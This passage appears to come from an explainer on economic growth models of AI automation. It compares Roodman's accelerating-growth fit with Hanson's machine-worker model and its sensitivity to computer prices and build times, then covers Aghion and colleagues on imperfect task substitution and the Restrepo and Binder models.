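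Roodman fitted a different curve, in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, with random shocks. His median date for infinite output is 2047. In his main estimate, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by 46%. The economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, so without shocks the next doubling should take about 13 years, which requires growth of 5.5% a year. Actual growth has been well below that rate. Roodman also mentions a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

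### Testing the assumptions

Nearly all the extra growth in Hanson's model comes from the falling price of computers. The table changes only that price.

| Price of computers | Growth with machine workers | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 18 months | 59% | −46% |
| Halves every 2 years | 45% | −35% |
| Halves every 4 years | 25% | −17% |
| Halves every 10 years | 12% | −7% |
| Stays the same | 4.3% | 0% |

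If computer prices stopped falling, an economy run by machine workers would grow no faster than the human economy before it. The price of processing power did halve about every 18 months between Moravec's 1999 laptop and the graphics card of 2025, but it need not always fall. 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, reports that memory chip prices have risen enough to start affecting the general price of goods in some rich countries. Because robots also need bodies, the model fits desk work better than manual work.

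Hanson also assumed that investors could produce any kind of capital instantly. If everything took a year to build, the year without income would have the same effect as a higher purchase price. The long-run growth rate would not change, because growth in the model depends on how fast computers get cheaper, not on how much they cost. But at an interest rate of 46.5%, the delay would make ordinary capital 59% more expensive and more than double the cost of machine workers, which also lose value while they are being built. With less of both, the economy's output at any date would be only about a seventh of what it would be with instant production, putting it more than four years behind.

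Perfect substitution is the most important assumption. Even in Hanson's version with reserved jobs, people's work makes up a constant 5% of the economy, so unlimited machines can still produce unlimited output. Aghion and colleagues consider tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose people must do a fifth of all tasks, machines do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the economy starts with the same amount of work going into every task, ten times as many machines raise output 3.6-fold, and an infinite number raise it only fivefold. Wages rise up to 25-fold, because people become the scarce input. In another of their examples, companies automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income.

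So the wage forecast depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks, however small those tasks are today. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks and possible regulation.

Restrepo's 2025 model, like Hanson's, assumes perfect substitution and an ever-growing supply of computing. But it omits the fixed factor, so wages stay positive instead of falling toward zero as they do in Hanson's model.

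Binder's 2026 estimate for a robot-run industry also assumes perfect substitution, but it uses realistic construction times instead of instant production and doesn't rely on falling computer prices. With constant computer prices, Hanson's model would give growth of only 4.3%, while Binder's economy grows many times faster because it makes all its own inputs, so no fixed factor limits its growth.
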